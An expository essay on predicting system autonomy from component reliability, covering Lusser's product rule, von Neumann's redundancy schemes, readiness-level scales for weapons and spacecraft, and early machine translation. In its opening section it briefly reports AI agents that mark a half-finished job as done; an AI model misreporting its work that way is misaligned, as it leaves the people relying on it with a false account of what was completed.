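# Forecasting when a system will work on its own from how well its parts work

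## Why working parts do not make a reliable whole

Engineers who want a machine to take over a job usually divide the job into functions and get them working one at a time. A guided missile needs a motor, a guidance unit, a control system, a fuze and a warhead. A translation program needs a dictionary and ways to handle grammar and choose between meanings. Once each function works, forecasters try to predict how soon a machine will do the whole job. They have done this many times since the 1950s, for weapons, translation, speech, cars and robots, and the machines have often arrived far later than predicted.

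People now ask the same question about AI agents, programs in which a language model takes one action after another towards a goal. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on such agents in *The Horizon Gap*. The gap in the title is that a model can solve a very hard problem in one step, but the system around it still cannot be relied on to finish a job of many steps. The agent forgets an earlier decision, or reports a half-finished job as done. They consider this the main obstacle to lasting practical use and leave open whether any general theory can predict how reliable an agent will be over a long task. A simple theory of that kind has existed for about eighty years for machines made of parts.

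### The terms, with a load of laundry

Suppose a company is building a machine to do a household's laundry. The machine has to perform ten functions: collect the clothes, empty the pockets, read the care labels, sort, load the drum, measure the detergent, wash, dry, fold, and put everything away.

Component capability means that one such function works when tested by itself. Machines have been able to wash clothes for generations. System autonomy means doing the whole job, as reliably as the job requires, with no person ready to step in. A machine can fall between the two. The company might employ people at remote screens to untangle the duvet covers. This is human fallback, in which people correct, advise or take over from a system described as automatic. Or the company might sell the machine only for towels and cotton shirts, which would narrow its operating domain, meaning the places,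 inputs and conditions in which a system is allowed to run. Both are sensible engineering, but an observer who does not know about them will think the machine is closer to autonomy than it is.

Reliability is the probability of completing a stated task under stated conditions without failure. This definition is almost unchanged from early missile work. *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems* (Carhart, 1952), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, defined reliability as a probability of success and pointed out that it falls if the task allows less error or lasts longer. A machine's reliability therefore varies with the task, so the laundry machine has one figure for towels and another for wool. Engineers often count reliability in nines. One nine is 90% success, two are 99% and three are 99.9%, so each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold.

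### The product rule

A series system fails if any one of its parts or steps fails. The laundry machine is close to a series system, because if it shrinks a jumper, folding the jumper perfectly afterwards doesn't make it wearable.

Write p1 for the probability that the first part works, p2 for the second, and so on up to pn. The whole works only if all the parts work. Probability theory gives the chance of that as the chance that part 1 works, times the chance that part 2 works given that part 1 did, times the chance that part 3 works given that both earlier ones did, and so on. This much is always true. If the parts also fail independently, then knowing that the earlier parts worked changes nothing about the later ones, and the expression reduces to

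R = p1 × p2 × ... × pn

With ten parts that each work 95% of the time, R is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The company's laundry machine could succeed in nineteen out of twenty demonstrations of each function and still spoil about four loads in ten.

By the same calculation, each of the ten parts must reach about 99.9% for the whole to reach 99%. When failure probabilities are small they nearly add up, so the ten parts' failure probabilities can total only about 1%. Raising a part from 95% to 99.9% means cutting its failures fiftyfold.

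Carhart calculated that a missile with fifty components in series, each 99% reliable, would be 60% reliable, and that one with three hundred would be 5% reliable. He took 95% as a reasonable target, because air forces of the time accepted about one aborted mission in twenty from piloted aircraft. To reach that target, a missile with five large components needs each to be 99% reliable, and one with fifty smaller components needs each to be 99.9% reliable.

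Engineers call the rule Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a German aircraft designer who worked on the V-1 flying bomb. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, write that the first ten V-1s all failed although the builders had carefully used high-quality parts, and that Lusser was called in to analyse the missile and soon derived the product law. An engineering textbook reproduced by Technocrazed gives a longer version, in which the design team first assumed that the missile would be as reliable as its weakest part. When that proved too optimistic, they used the average reliability of the parts, which was worse. In this version the mathematician Erich Pieruschka helped to formulate the law, so the credit is a little uncertain.

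The three rules can give very different estimates. If nine parts of a system each work 99% of the time and a tenth works 90% of the time, the average is 98%, the weakest part is 90%, and the product is 82%. The first two rules are wrong, but people still use them informally. Someone who hears that all the parts of a system work "about 95% of the time" and assumes the whole system does too is averaging the parts.

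The V-2, the German ballistic rocket of the same years, shows how much work it took to turn working parts into a reliable weapon. Rocket motors and fuels had been sold commercially since the 1930s, but Carhart reports that only two of the first eighteen V-2s worked. The Germans fired some 3,000 in development, testing and training, and made about 62,000 changes to a design of roughly 30,000 parts. One fault, which broke up about half of the successfully launched rockets in the air, took around 300 launches to solve. By the end of the campaign against London and Antwerp, reliability had reached 75 or 80%.

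### Late, then sudden

The rule has a second consequence, which matters more for forecasting. As the parts improve steadily, the whole does not.

| Success per step | Job of 10 steps | Job of 100 steps | Job of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 97% | 74% | 5% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

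In a job of 100 steps, parts that improve from 90% to 97% take the whole from nothing to almost nothing. Then, between 97% and 99.9% per step, success on the whole job climbs from 5% to 90%. What counts is the expected number of failures per job, which is the number of steps n times the failure rate per step q. The product is close to e^(−nq). At 97% per step a job of 100 steps meets three failures on average and rarely gets through; at 99.9% it meets a tenth of one. (This treats the hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, as the same at every step.)

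Two observers of the same technology can therefore both forecast badly. One sees that the parts work 97% of the time and thinks the job is nearly done, although their failure rate must still fall thirtyfold. The other sees that the machines have hardly ever finished in years of attempts and concludes that they never will. That forecast may soon prove wrong, because the success rate of the whole stays low for a long time and then rises quickly as the parts improve.

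How long the wait lasts depends on how much work it takes to add each nine of reliability (going from 90% to 99%, for example), which can't be calculated from the product rule. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who used to run the vision team for Tesla's driver-assistance system, has a rule of thumb: "Every single nine is the same amount of work." Nikhil Mungel, an engineer writing in VentureBeat, applies it to office workflows built on language models. In his example, a company runs a ten-step workflow ten times a day. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, something breaks about once a day. At 99.99%, something breaks about once in three months, which is when he thinks it begins to feel like dependable software. If Karpathy is right, getting a demonstration to work 90% of the time is only the first of several equal stages of work, even if the demonstration looks finished. But his rule is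 a practitioner's impression, and Mungel offers no measurements to support it. Each nine might take more work as the easy faults run out, or less as the tools improve.

### Spares and votes

The product rule assumes that any failure is fatal, that the parts fail independently, and that nobody repairs anything along the way. Real systems break all three assumptions, some of them by design.

Carhart saw the lack of spares as one of the main differences between a missile and a piloted aircraft, which has standby equipment and a copilot. Suppose a guidance system works 75% of the time. If a missile carries two, and the second takes over when the first fails, guidance fails only when both do, which happens 1/4 × 1/4, or about 6%, of the time. The reliability of guidance rises to about 94% without any improvement in the component. The second system adds weight and cost, and the device that switches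 between them has to be reliable too.

A designer can meet that last condition even if the switch consists of parts as unreliable as the rest. The mathematician John von Neumann showed this in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that he gave in 1952 and published in 1956. He imagined a computing network in which every element gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of everything else. Without error correction, such a network gradually loses stored information. The probability that a one-bit memory is correct starts at 1, and its margin over one half is multiplied by 1 − 2ε at every cycle.

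Von Neumann's first remedy was to build three copies of the network and let a majority element, itself unreliable, take a vote. If each copy errs with probability η, the result errs with probability

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

where 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two copies out of three are wrong. With copies that err 5% of the time and a voting element that errs 1% of the time, the vote errs 1.7% of the time. Repeated voting keeps errors down only if ε is below one in six. Above that, more voting brings the output closer to a coin toss. Even one in six assumes a favourable layout, in which the three inputs to every vote ought to agree and go wrong independently. For the construction that he could prove to work for any network, the elements had to err less than 0.73% of the time.

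This method also triples the hardware for each further step in the chain of operations. At 160 steps, by von Neumann's count, it would need more elements than the universe has electrons. The hardware for his second scheme grows far more slowly. It carries each signal on a bundle of lines, reads the bundle as "yes" if at least 93% of the lines are on and as "no" if at most 7% are, and follows each operation with a stage that pushes the lines back towards agreement. The scheme requires elements that err less than about 1.07% of the time. With elements that err 0.5% of the time, the chance that an operation fails is 2.7% with 1,000 lines per bundle and about two in ten billion with 10,000. He estimated that a computer of 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000 lines per bundle to run eight hours between errors. He called this impractical for the components of his day, but not for the far smaller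 ones he could imagine, or for the brain. Gács (1986), in later work on the same problem, also found that massive parallelism is unavoidable and that stored information needs constant upkeep because it otherwise decays.

Unreliable parts can make a reliable whole if each part is good enough to pass a threshold and the system has enough copies of it. It must also be possible to find the majority among the copies' outputs. Von Neumann could take this for granted because his signals were all "yes" or "no". It is much less clear how three machines would vote on how to fold a shirt, or on the best translation of a paragraph.

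### Failures with a shared cause

Von Neumann assumed independent errors for simplicity but conceded that dependent ones were "a good deal more realistic". Nuclear engineers have had the most reason to worry about dependent failures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common-cause failures as failures of several components from a shared root cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concludes from operating experience that they are a significant reason safety systems are unavailable, because they can make redundant components fail together.

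Assuming that parts fail independently can greatly overstate a system's reliability. A system might have ten copies of a part and need only one to work. If each copy fails in 1% of trials, independently of the others, all ten fail together once in 10^20 trials. But if one in a hundred of each copy's failures comes from something that hits all the copies at once, such as a flood or a mistake in the shared design, all ten fail together about once in 10,000 trials, the same rate as for two independent copies.

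The standard reliability formulas assume that parts fail independently. If parts tend to fail together, the formulas overestimate the reliability of a system with spares but underestimate that of a system with parts in series, which people often miss. TU Berlin's course notes, *System Reliability*, rightly call independence a modelling assumption and give the example of components on one power supply, but warn only that the formulas are too optimistic in such a case. *Product Rule*, by the software company PTC, explains that if two parts in series always fail together, the pair is exactly as reliable as one of them. Two 90% parts in series are therefore 81% reliable if they fail independently and 90% reliable if they always fail together. For two 90% spares, the figures are 99% and 90%.

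For the ten laundry functions at 95%, the 60% is one point in a range. The machine completes 50% of loads if no two failures fall on the same load, and 95% if all the failures fall on the same loads. The second pattern is quite plausible where some loads are hard. A tangled heap of wet wool might make sorting, loading and folding all fail, while a basket of towels causes no failures. A forecaster who multiplied the parts' success rates would then underestimate the machine's average success rate. A second machine of the same design would also fail on the same heap.

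### Checking and trying again

People and computer programs break the assumption that nothing gets repaired more often than any other, because they can check their work and redo it. If a step succeeds 95% of the time, a check catches nine failures in ten, and each caught failure gets one more attempt with the same chance of success, the step succeeds 99.3% of the time overall. Ten such steps in a row then all succeed 93% of the time instead of 60%, and a hundred all succeed 48% of the time instead of 0.6%.

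Most of the remaining failures in this example are ones the check missed. More attempts don't fix those, so a better check would help more than a third try. Retrying also helps only if the failure is reversible, which shrinking a jumper is not, and if the second attempt has a real chance of going differently. It doesn't have that chance if it repeats the misreading of the care label that caused the first failure. Experiments are needed to find out how far AI agents meet these conditions.

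Sometimes a person makes the repair. Mungel recommends that a workflow check each output, retry a limited number of times and then hand the case to a person. This is sound engineering advice, but the completion rate he proposes to track counts explicit hand-overs as well as successes. A company could report 99.9% on that measure while its staff did a fifth of the work. The figure would be accurate for the service as a whole but would badly overstate how much the system does on its own.

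### Whose 95%?

All these calculations rely on success rates for the parts that someone had to measure under particular conditions. Carhart warned that heat in flight could make the performance of electronic tubes vary far more than laboratory tests would show, and that designers without good data on real conditions might build missiles to survive the test chamber instead. After the war, the Americans fired 68 captured V-2s in New Mexico, drawing on German experience and technicians. The launches succeeded 47% of the time, against about 75% in combat, and the Americans could establish the cause of only six of the 36 failures. A speaker at the *6th Joint Military-Industry Guided Missile Reliability Symposium* (1960) argued that anyone choosing targets would prefer a low reliability known for certain to a perfect one estimated with little confidence.

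Multiplying the reliabilities of a system's parts can give too pessimistic a forecast, as Lusser's own prediction shows. In the mid-1950s he headed the reliability section at the US Army's rocket centre in Huntsville, Alabama, under Wernher von Braun. The reporter Reid Collins recalls in The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law* that Lusser told him "man can never go to the moon" because too much could go wrong. Lusser died in January 1969, six months before the landing. *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle* (Jones, 2018) reports that mathematical risk analysis for the Apollo moon programme gave such pessimistic results that NASA stopped doing it. The landings succeeded, but Jones blames the same decision for the design of the Space Shuttle, which engineers drew up without risk analysis and which proved needlessly dangerous. The multiplication failed as a forecast of what people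 could achieve, but NASA would have done well to keep using it to find weak points in its designs.

The product rule explains one kind of delay, and it explains it only where the job really resembles a series. A machine may also be late for other reasons, and each technology's history has to be asked about them separately:

- Does joining the parts create faults that none of them had alone?
- Is the remainder of the job harder than the portion that machines already do, so that early progress overstates the pace?
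- How much of the remaining failure comes from rare situations that nobody thought to test?
- Once a machine is safe enough, how long does it take to prove it?
- What does one failure cost, and how many nines do users demand because of it?
- Do forecasters habitually name early dates, whatever the technology?

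## Weapons and spacecraft: rating the readiness of parts and of whole systems

Defence and space agencies often commit to building a system while some of its parts exist only in a laboratory, so they need a way to judge how far along each part is. NASA introduced technology readiness levels for this purpose in the 1980s, and the US Department of Defense later adopted them. Each higher level requires a more complete version of the part, tested in conditions closer to real use.

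| Level | What engineers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles hold |
| 2 | Someone has formulated a concept or application |
| 3 | Analysis and experiments support the critical function |
| 4 | The components work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | The components work together in realistic simulated conditions |
| 6 | A model or prototype works in realistic simulated conditions |
| 7 | A prototype works in operational conditions |
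| 8 | The finished article passes its tests |
| 9 | The finished article succeeds on real missions |

A new aircraft radio is at level 4 when its basic components work together on a bench in improvised form. *Best Practices* (1999), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, uses the same example for the higher levels. At level 6, engineers have built a version of the radio not yet tailored to any aircraft and shown that it works in a laboratory. At level 7, the radio sits in a case much like the final one and works aboard a substitute aircraft. At level 9, it has worked on several test missions aboard the aircraft it was meant for.

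A part can reach level 9 and still be unreliable. A radio that works on 80% of flights has about one chance in three of getting through five test missions without a fault. The scale also doesn't require a part to work with the equipment around it until late. GAO recommends reaching level 7 before the Pentagon commits to developing a weapon, but the radio in the example doesn't have to work alongside the other cockpit equipment until level 8.

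### Immature parts and late programmes

GAO asked the managers of 23 technologies to rate how mature each was when it entered a product. Nineteen came from five weapon programmes, and four came from Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. Four of the products had been in development long enough to be compared with their original plans.

| Product | Levels of key parts at launch | Cost growth | Schedule slippage |
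|---|---|---|---|
| BAT anti-tank weapon | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | none | none |
| Ford's Jaguar car | 8 | none | none |

The contrast is large, but the study's design can't show how much of it the parts caused. The managers gave their ratings after they knew how things had turned out. The auditors chose the companies for their success, but chose weapon programmes to include some with problems and some without. Changes in scope and funding also delayed the Comanche.

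The Pentagon also commits to a delivery date at an earlier stage of a technology's development than the companies do. Ford worked on its voice controls for about ten years before adding them to the Jaguar's development programme, and Hughes put off its satellite for over ten years until the solar cells were ready. "None" in the last column means that the waiting happened before anyone had promised a delivery date. Waiting probably costs less at that stage, since industry experts told GAO that solving a problem before product development saves ten times as much as solving it afterwards. But it doesn't follow that mature parts shorten the total time from idea to working product.

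Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007) analysed a larger sample of 28 NASA spacecraft programmes in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*. Programmes that started at technology readiness level 4 took, on average, 78% longer than first estimated. The average overrun was 57% for programmes that started at level 5, 20% at level 6, 19% at level 7 and 7% at level 8.

They fitted these averages with the curve

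expected slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × level)

which means that each additional level cuts the expected slippage by about 43%. The fit looks excellent, with an R² of 0.94, but it is a fit to five averages of about six programmes each. Individual programmes varied far more. At every level at least one finished almost on schedule, while a similar curve fitted to the worst cases reaches about 210% at level 4. For a programme starting at level 6, Dubos and colleagues calculate that adding 30% to the schedule leaves an even chance of overrunning it, and that adding 43% brings the chance down to one in five. Those figures assume that slippage follows a bell curve, which 28 programmes are too few to establish.

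Slippage also depends partly on the original forecast. A programme with immature parts can finish on time if its managers allowed plenty of time at the start, which Dubos and colleagues suspect happened in the punctual programmes at levels 4 and 5. New weapons programmes also compete for money by promising unique performance at low cost, and this pressure could lead to both immature parts and an optimistic delivery date. In that case, maturing the parts would remove only some of the delay. The correlation is still useful to a forecaster, who can expect official schedules to slip more when the parts are immature, whatever the reason.

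A later exploratory analysis by GAO (2019) found a similar pattern in 17 weapon programmes in production. It linked three practices to significantly lower growth in cost and schedule. One was showing, before development starts, that every critical technology works in nearly its final form under realistic conditions. The sample is small, and managers who insist on mature technology may well be more careful about everything else.

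The Pentagon often starts programmes before their technologies are mature. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examined a fast-track route that is supposed to take programmes no more than five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technologies, meaning technology readiness level 6 or lower (satellites count as mature at 6, because testing in space is hard), and some were at 3 or 4. Of the eight such programmes still on the route, seven still had immature technologies. The F-15EX fighter entered at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years, but it also had other advantages because it updates an aircraft that has flown since the 1970s. Another eleven programmes started without identifying their critical technologies. The Army took seven years to identify those for its XM30 infantry vehicle, and then found that several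 were immature.

Across the Pentagon's major programmes, the expected time from start to first usable delivery is now just over twelve years. Immature parts are only one cause of delay. In November 2025, for example, the Secretary of the Navy cut the Constellation frigate programme from twenty ships to two after the ship's design had been unstable for years.

### One number for many parts

Dubos and colleagues gave each spacecraft a single readiness level by averaging the levels of its components, weighted by their share of the cost, and rounding down, so that 4.62 became 4. They argued that cheap components seldom delay a programme and that the least mature of the expensive ones usually do. This is reasonable for analysing past programmes, but a cheap part can also keep a spacecraft on the ground.

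Simpler summaries, such as the average or the lowest level, are worse. *The TRA Tool* (Popovich, 2025), a talk by a spacecraft engineer at Northrop Grumman, gives the example of a system with parts at levels 9, 9, 7, 6 and 5. The average is 7.2, which is above the usual threshold for starting development, even though one part has not got beyond improvised hardware. The lowest level is 5, but it would also be 5 if all five parts were at that level, which would leave the engineers far more work to do.

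The number of parts also matters, because a system isn't ready until its last part is. If each of ten parts has a 90% chance of being ready by a certain date, and their delays are independent, the chance that all ten are ready is 35%, by the same product rule that applies to failures. Dubos and Saleh therefore treat a spacecraft as a portfolio of instruments and study how the number of instruments and the spread of their readiness levels affect delivery.

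Neither the average nor the lowest level includes any information about how the parts connect. Ten parts can have up to 45 connections between pairs, and an assessor can fill in a list of technology readiness levels without rating any of them. On the Comanche, the Army wanted to replace separate radios, navigation and communication equipment with modules sharing one processor. The contractor had trouble getting the modules to work at the same time within the permitted size and weight, and about ten years after the programme began the avionics had not got past level 5. Heat is another common problem. *Application of System and Integration Readiness Levels to Department of Defense Research* (Ross, 2016) describes a classic case in which the designers of a new device leave its cooling until last, and the device then overwhelms the aircraft meant to carry it.

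### Rating the connections

Brian Sauser and his group at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed a second scale, the Integration Readiness Level, to rate the connections between parts. In *Determining System Interoperability using an Integration Readiness Level*, Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2006) illustrated it with the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 because ground software supplied thruster data in pound-force units when the navigators expected metric units. They rated the two sides of the connection at technology levels 8 and 9, but the connection at only 5, because the two sides could exchange data but could not reliably interpret it. They assigned the connection's rating years after the accident and partly by assumption, so the example illustrates the idea without testing it.

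An integration readiness level describes one pair of connected parts. At level 1, engineers have identified the connection and can describe it. At level 3 the two parts are compatible, at level 6 they can exchange information in a form each can use, and at level 7 engineers have verified that the connection works. The group later added level 8 for connections proved in tests of the full system and level 9 for those proved on real missions. The early definitions came from computer networking and suited connections that carry data better than those that carry heat or vibration. Popovich lists more recent definitions, which depend on where engineers have tested the connection, much like the technology scale. He still doubts that one number can describe a connection that is mechanical, electrical and thermal at once.

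Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez, in *System Maturity Indices for Decision Support in the Defense Acquisition Process*, combine the two scales into a system readiness level. They divide every rating by 9, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Let t1, t2 and so on be the technology ratings of the parts, and let rij be the integration rating between part i and part j. A part's connection to itself counts as 1, and a missing connection counts as 0. The score of part i is

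Si = (ri1 × t1 + ri2 × t2 + ... + rin × tn) / mi

where mi is the number of connections that part i has, including the one to itself. The system's score is the average of the parts' scores.

In one example, part A is at technology level 9 and parts B and C are at level 6. A connects to B at integration level 1, B connects to C at level 7, and A and C do not connect. Dividing each level by 9 gives technology ratings of 1, 0.67 and 0.67, and integration ratings of 0.11 and 0.78.

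- Part A: (1 + 0.11 × 0.67) / 2 = 0.54
- Part B: (0.11 × 1 + 0.67 + 0.78 × 0.67) / 3 = 0.43
- Part C: (0.78 × 0.67 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.59
- System: 0.52

The average technology rating is 0.78, so someone who looked only at the parts would think this system was much further along. If the connection between A and B were at level 9, the score would be 0.72. Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez also score a planned robotic mission to service the Hubble Space Telescope. Its six main technologies were all at levels 6 to 8, but its connections were rated from 2 to 6. The system as a whole scored 0.48, which they class as still in technology development.

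### Whether the arithmetic is valid

The formula has a weakness when all three parts are fully mature. If A, B, C and the connection between B and C are all at level 9, and the connection between A and B is at level 1, the system still scores 0.75, even though engineers have only identified what has to pass between A and B. Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez give two tables for converting scores into stages of development, and a system at 0.75 is in development according to one and in production according to the other.

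The cause is again averaging, this time over connections as well as parts. Ross, of the Air Force Research Laboratory, responds to a warning from Edouard Kujawski, a critic of the index, that maturity in one component can hide immaturity in another. Ross's revised formula multiplies each part's technology level by the average rating of its connections to other parts and by its manufacturing readiness rating. He scales the last two ratings against what a programme should have reached by its current stage. In his example, three parts at level 7 with two connections at 7 and one at 4 give a system level of 6. For the three mature parts above, assuming that manufacturing is ready, his method gives part scores of 1, 5 and 9 and a system level of 5. The low scores point to the connection between A and B.

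A more basic objection to both formulas is that readiness levels are ordinal, so they show only the order of maturity. Level 6 is more mature than level 3 but not twice as mature, and the steps between levels need not be equal. In the NASA data, average slippage was 37 percentage points lower at level 6 than at level 5, but only one point lower at level 7 than at level 6. Compare a system whose two parts are at levels 5 and 8 with one whose parts are both at level 6. The first has the higher average level, 6.5 against 6. But if each level is replaced by its average slippage in those data, the second looks better, with an average of 20% against 32%. The definitions of the levels give no reason to prefer one set of numbers to the other. Multiplying the ratings, as in 0.78 × 0.67 in the example above, is no safer, because they are not probabilities and their product does not represent a proportion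 of anything.

The closest thing to a reply from the index's inventors is Sauser's *System Maturity and Architecture Assessment Methods, Processes, and Tools* (2012). Sauser concedes that the method has not made assessments less subjective, but he defends measures based on judgement because systems engineers have little objective data and because such measures can capture things that more objective ones miss. This is fair, but it answers a different complaint. Even if two raters agreed on every level, their score would still depend on how the levels were numbered.

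Ross's version answers the objection better, although he doesn't present it as an answer. His rule is that a programme should advance only when its system level equals the average technology level of its parts. If no scaled rating may exceed 1, a safeguard he suggests, the two can be equal only when every connection has reached its target and every part is ready for manufacture. The rule is then a checklist, and it gives the same result however the levels are numbered because it doesn't depend on the size of the shortfall.

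There is also little evidence that a system readiness level predicts delay. The first attempt to calibrate one relied on a survey sent to 30 experts, a third of whom replied. In 2008 Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez listed case studies of completed and failed projects as future work, and in 2025 Popovich was still proposing to score past programmes to learn what a normal trend looks like.

A forecaster can use the idea without the arithmetic by listing every pair of parts that must work together and recording the most realistic test each pair has passed. Connecting the parts needs its own time estimate because it can take as long as developing them. One acquisition official told GAO that integrating a new technology into a weapon is about as difficult as inventing it. If that is roughly right, a schedule based only on the readiness of the parts leaves out about half the work.

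## Machine translation since 1954

The first people who tried to translate by computer had to guess which parts a system would need, whereas missile engineers know roughly which parts a missile needs. Their guesses included a dictionary, rules for word order and a way to choose between the meanings of a word, and by 1954 a machine had a limited version of each. Computers began to translate ordinary text well about sixty years later, after engineers had stopped building those parts separately.

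### Six rules and sixty sentences

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences, and a computer printed them in English. Linguists at Georgetown University had designed the system and IBM had programmed it. It had 250 vocabulary items (stems and endings as well as whole words) and six rules (Hutchins 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). The linguists had chosen more than sixty sentences for the demonstration, mostly about chemistry.

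Each dictionary entry held one or two English equivalents and up to three number codes. The first code selected a rule. The other two were there for the rules of neighbouring words to check. One of the sentences, in the project's own spelling, was *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*. The program worked through it like this:

| Piece | Possible English | What the program did | Result |
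|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | Copied the only equivalent (rule 6) | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal / angle | Found code 222 on the next piece, so took the second equivalent (rule 2) | angle |
| -a | of / nothing | Found no code 23 just before, so took the first equivalent and moved it in front (rule 3) | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | Copied it (rule 6) | is determined |
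| otnoshyenyi- | relation / the relation | Found code 25 in the following word, so took the second equivalent (rule 5) | the relation |
| -yem | by / nothing | Found no code 23, so put "by" in front (rule 3) | by the relation |
| dlyin-, -i | length; of / nothing | Copied the stem, then put "of" in front (rules 6 and 3) | of length |
| dug-, -i | arc; of / nothing | The same again | of arc |
| k | to / for | Found code 221 on the next piece, so took the first equivalent (rule 2) | to |
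| radyius-, -u | radius; to / nothing | Copied the stem, then found code 23 on *k*, so added nothing for the ending (rules 6 and 3) | radius |

The printer produced "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."

The choice between "coal" and "angle" impressed reporters, but it depended only on spelling, because Russian has two separate words that take different endings. The program had no categories for nouns or verbs, and the linguists had avoided conjugation by storing "is determined" as a single unit.

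*The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins, 1994) reprints the newspaper reports of the demonstration. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that machines might be translating in important fields of several languages "five, perhaps three, years hence". *Electronic Brain Translates Russian* (Chemical and Engineering News, 1954) reports that he thought scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as a hundred rules. But he also compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk, and said that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and take out an English one.

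The six rules covered only sentences that the linguists had picked to suit them, so they gave little evidence of how hard it would be to expand to a hundred. None of the sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause, and the rules could use only neighbouring items. Hutchins thinks that the program could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same patterns. The linguists had written dictionary entries and codes specially for the twenty or so sentences on other subjects, which the journalists liked best. After Georgetown received money for a full project in 1956, Dostert's team studied the coding for a few months and then abandoned the method he had extrapolated from.

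### The box in the pen

In 1952, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation. In 1958 he toured almost all the American research centres. Many of the people he met had thought a working system was close because they had solved a large number of problems quickly. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), Bar-Hillel replied that the solved problems were "just the simplest ones" and that the few remaining were very hard.

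*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), an appendix that became more famous than the survey it belonged to, uses some counting to show how people misjudge how close a program is to translating on its own. Suppose a Russian sentence of twenty words has a few tens of thousands of possible renderings, because many of its words have several English equivalents. A program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three options each, so 81 renderings remain (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). The program has ruled out more than 99% of the possibilities, so the job looks nearly finished. But a random choice among the remaining renderings is right once in 81 times, and those four words remain because the program's methods don't work on them. Bar-Hillel borrowed the name "80% fallacy" for this mistake. The last 20% of the work takes many times the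 effort of the first 80%, though people expect it to take a quarter as much.

Bar-Hillel's example of a hard case is the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy finding his toy box. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the enclosure because they know that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, a fact they can't get from the grammar or the surrounding words. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started the field, had suggested that a word's meaning becomes clear if one looks at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel answered that this is true only for an intelligent reader, who also uses knowledge of the world.

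Bar-Hillel's colleagues always asked why the machine could not be given the knowledge it lacked, and he dismissed this as a demand for a "universal encyclopedia". The facts that people know are in a sense infinite, because people infer new ones as they need them. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine, without having memorised either fact. Macklovitch (1995) considers this instant inference, more than the quantity of facts, to be the core of the argument.

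Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how common such sentences were, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But even if they were rare, he concluded, anyone who wanted a dependable translation would have to check every sentence, because nobody would know which ones the machine had mistranslated. He was especially worried by the fashion for output that would read smoothly and be correct "95%" of the time, since readers would have no sign of where the errors were. He would have preferred a clumsy text that offered an editor several choices.

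Bar-Hillel was right that the remaining problems would cause a long delay. But he also claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out that "pen" means an enclosure, not a writing tool, in "The box was in the pen", and language models now do this routinely. He also expected a more modest goal to be reached too soon. In 1960 he thought commercial translation by a machine and a human editor had a serious chance within a few years, but two years later, in *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962), he judged that no such partnership was economic. In the same article, he rejected using learning machines for translation as premature at best.

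### What ten years of work had produced

The American agencies that funded the research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review it. ALPAC (1966) found that no one had machine-translated general scientific text without human help, and saw no immediate prospect of it. When Georgetown tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, it needed editors. The edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones.

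The committee also reported a test of readers. In physics, people who read raw machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people who read a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing reduced these gaps to 3%, 11% and 13%. In the earth sciences, editing barely helped comprehension, which was 25% lower with raw output and 23% lower with edited output.

Four systems translated an article on space biology that lists the seeds of wheat, peas, pine and other plants. The list includes the Russian word *luk*, which can mean an onion or a bow, and none of the systems chose between the meanings. Two found both meanings in their dictionaries and printed "onion/bow", and the other two left the word in Russian.

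ALPAC pointed out that the 1954 sentences were more readable than these samples from ten years later. Hutchins calls the comparison invalid because the first system was a showcase for a few chosen sentences, while the later ones had to translate whatever text they were given. This is a fair defence of the later systems, and it also means that forecasters should never have used the readability of the 1954 output.

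A chapter of the report, *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, puts government spending on machine translation and related subjects at about $20 million over ten years. Soon afterwards, only a few American projects remained (Nelson, *Science*, 1967). The best forecast in the report came from Victor Yngve of MIT. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers could obtain the basic knowledge it required.

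### Weather bulletins

Canada publishes its weather forecasts in English and French. In the early 1970s the translators found the work so tedious that few stayed longer than six months, and one suggested that a computer might do it. A team at the University of Montreal built METEO, a system that went into regular use in May 1977.

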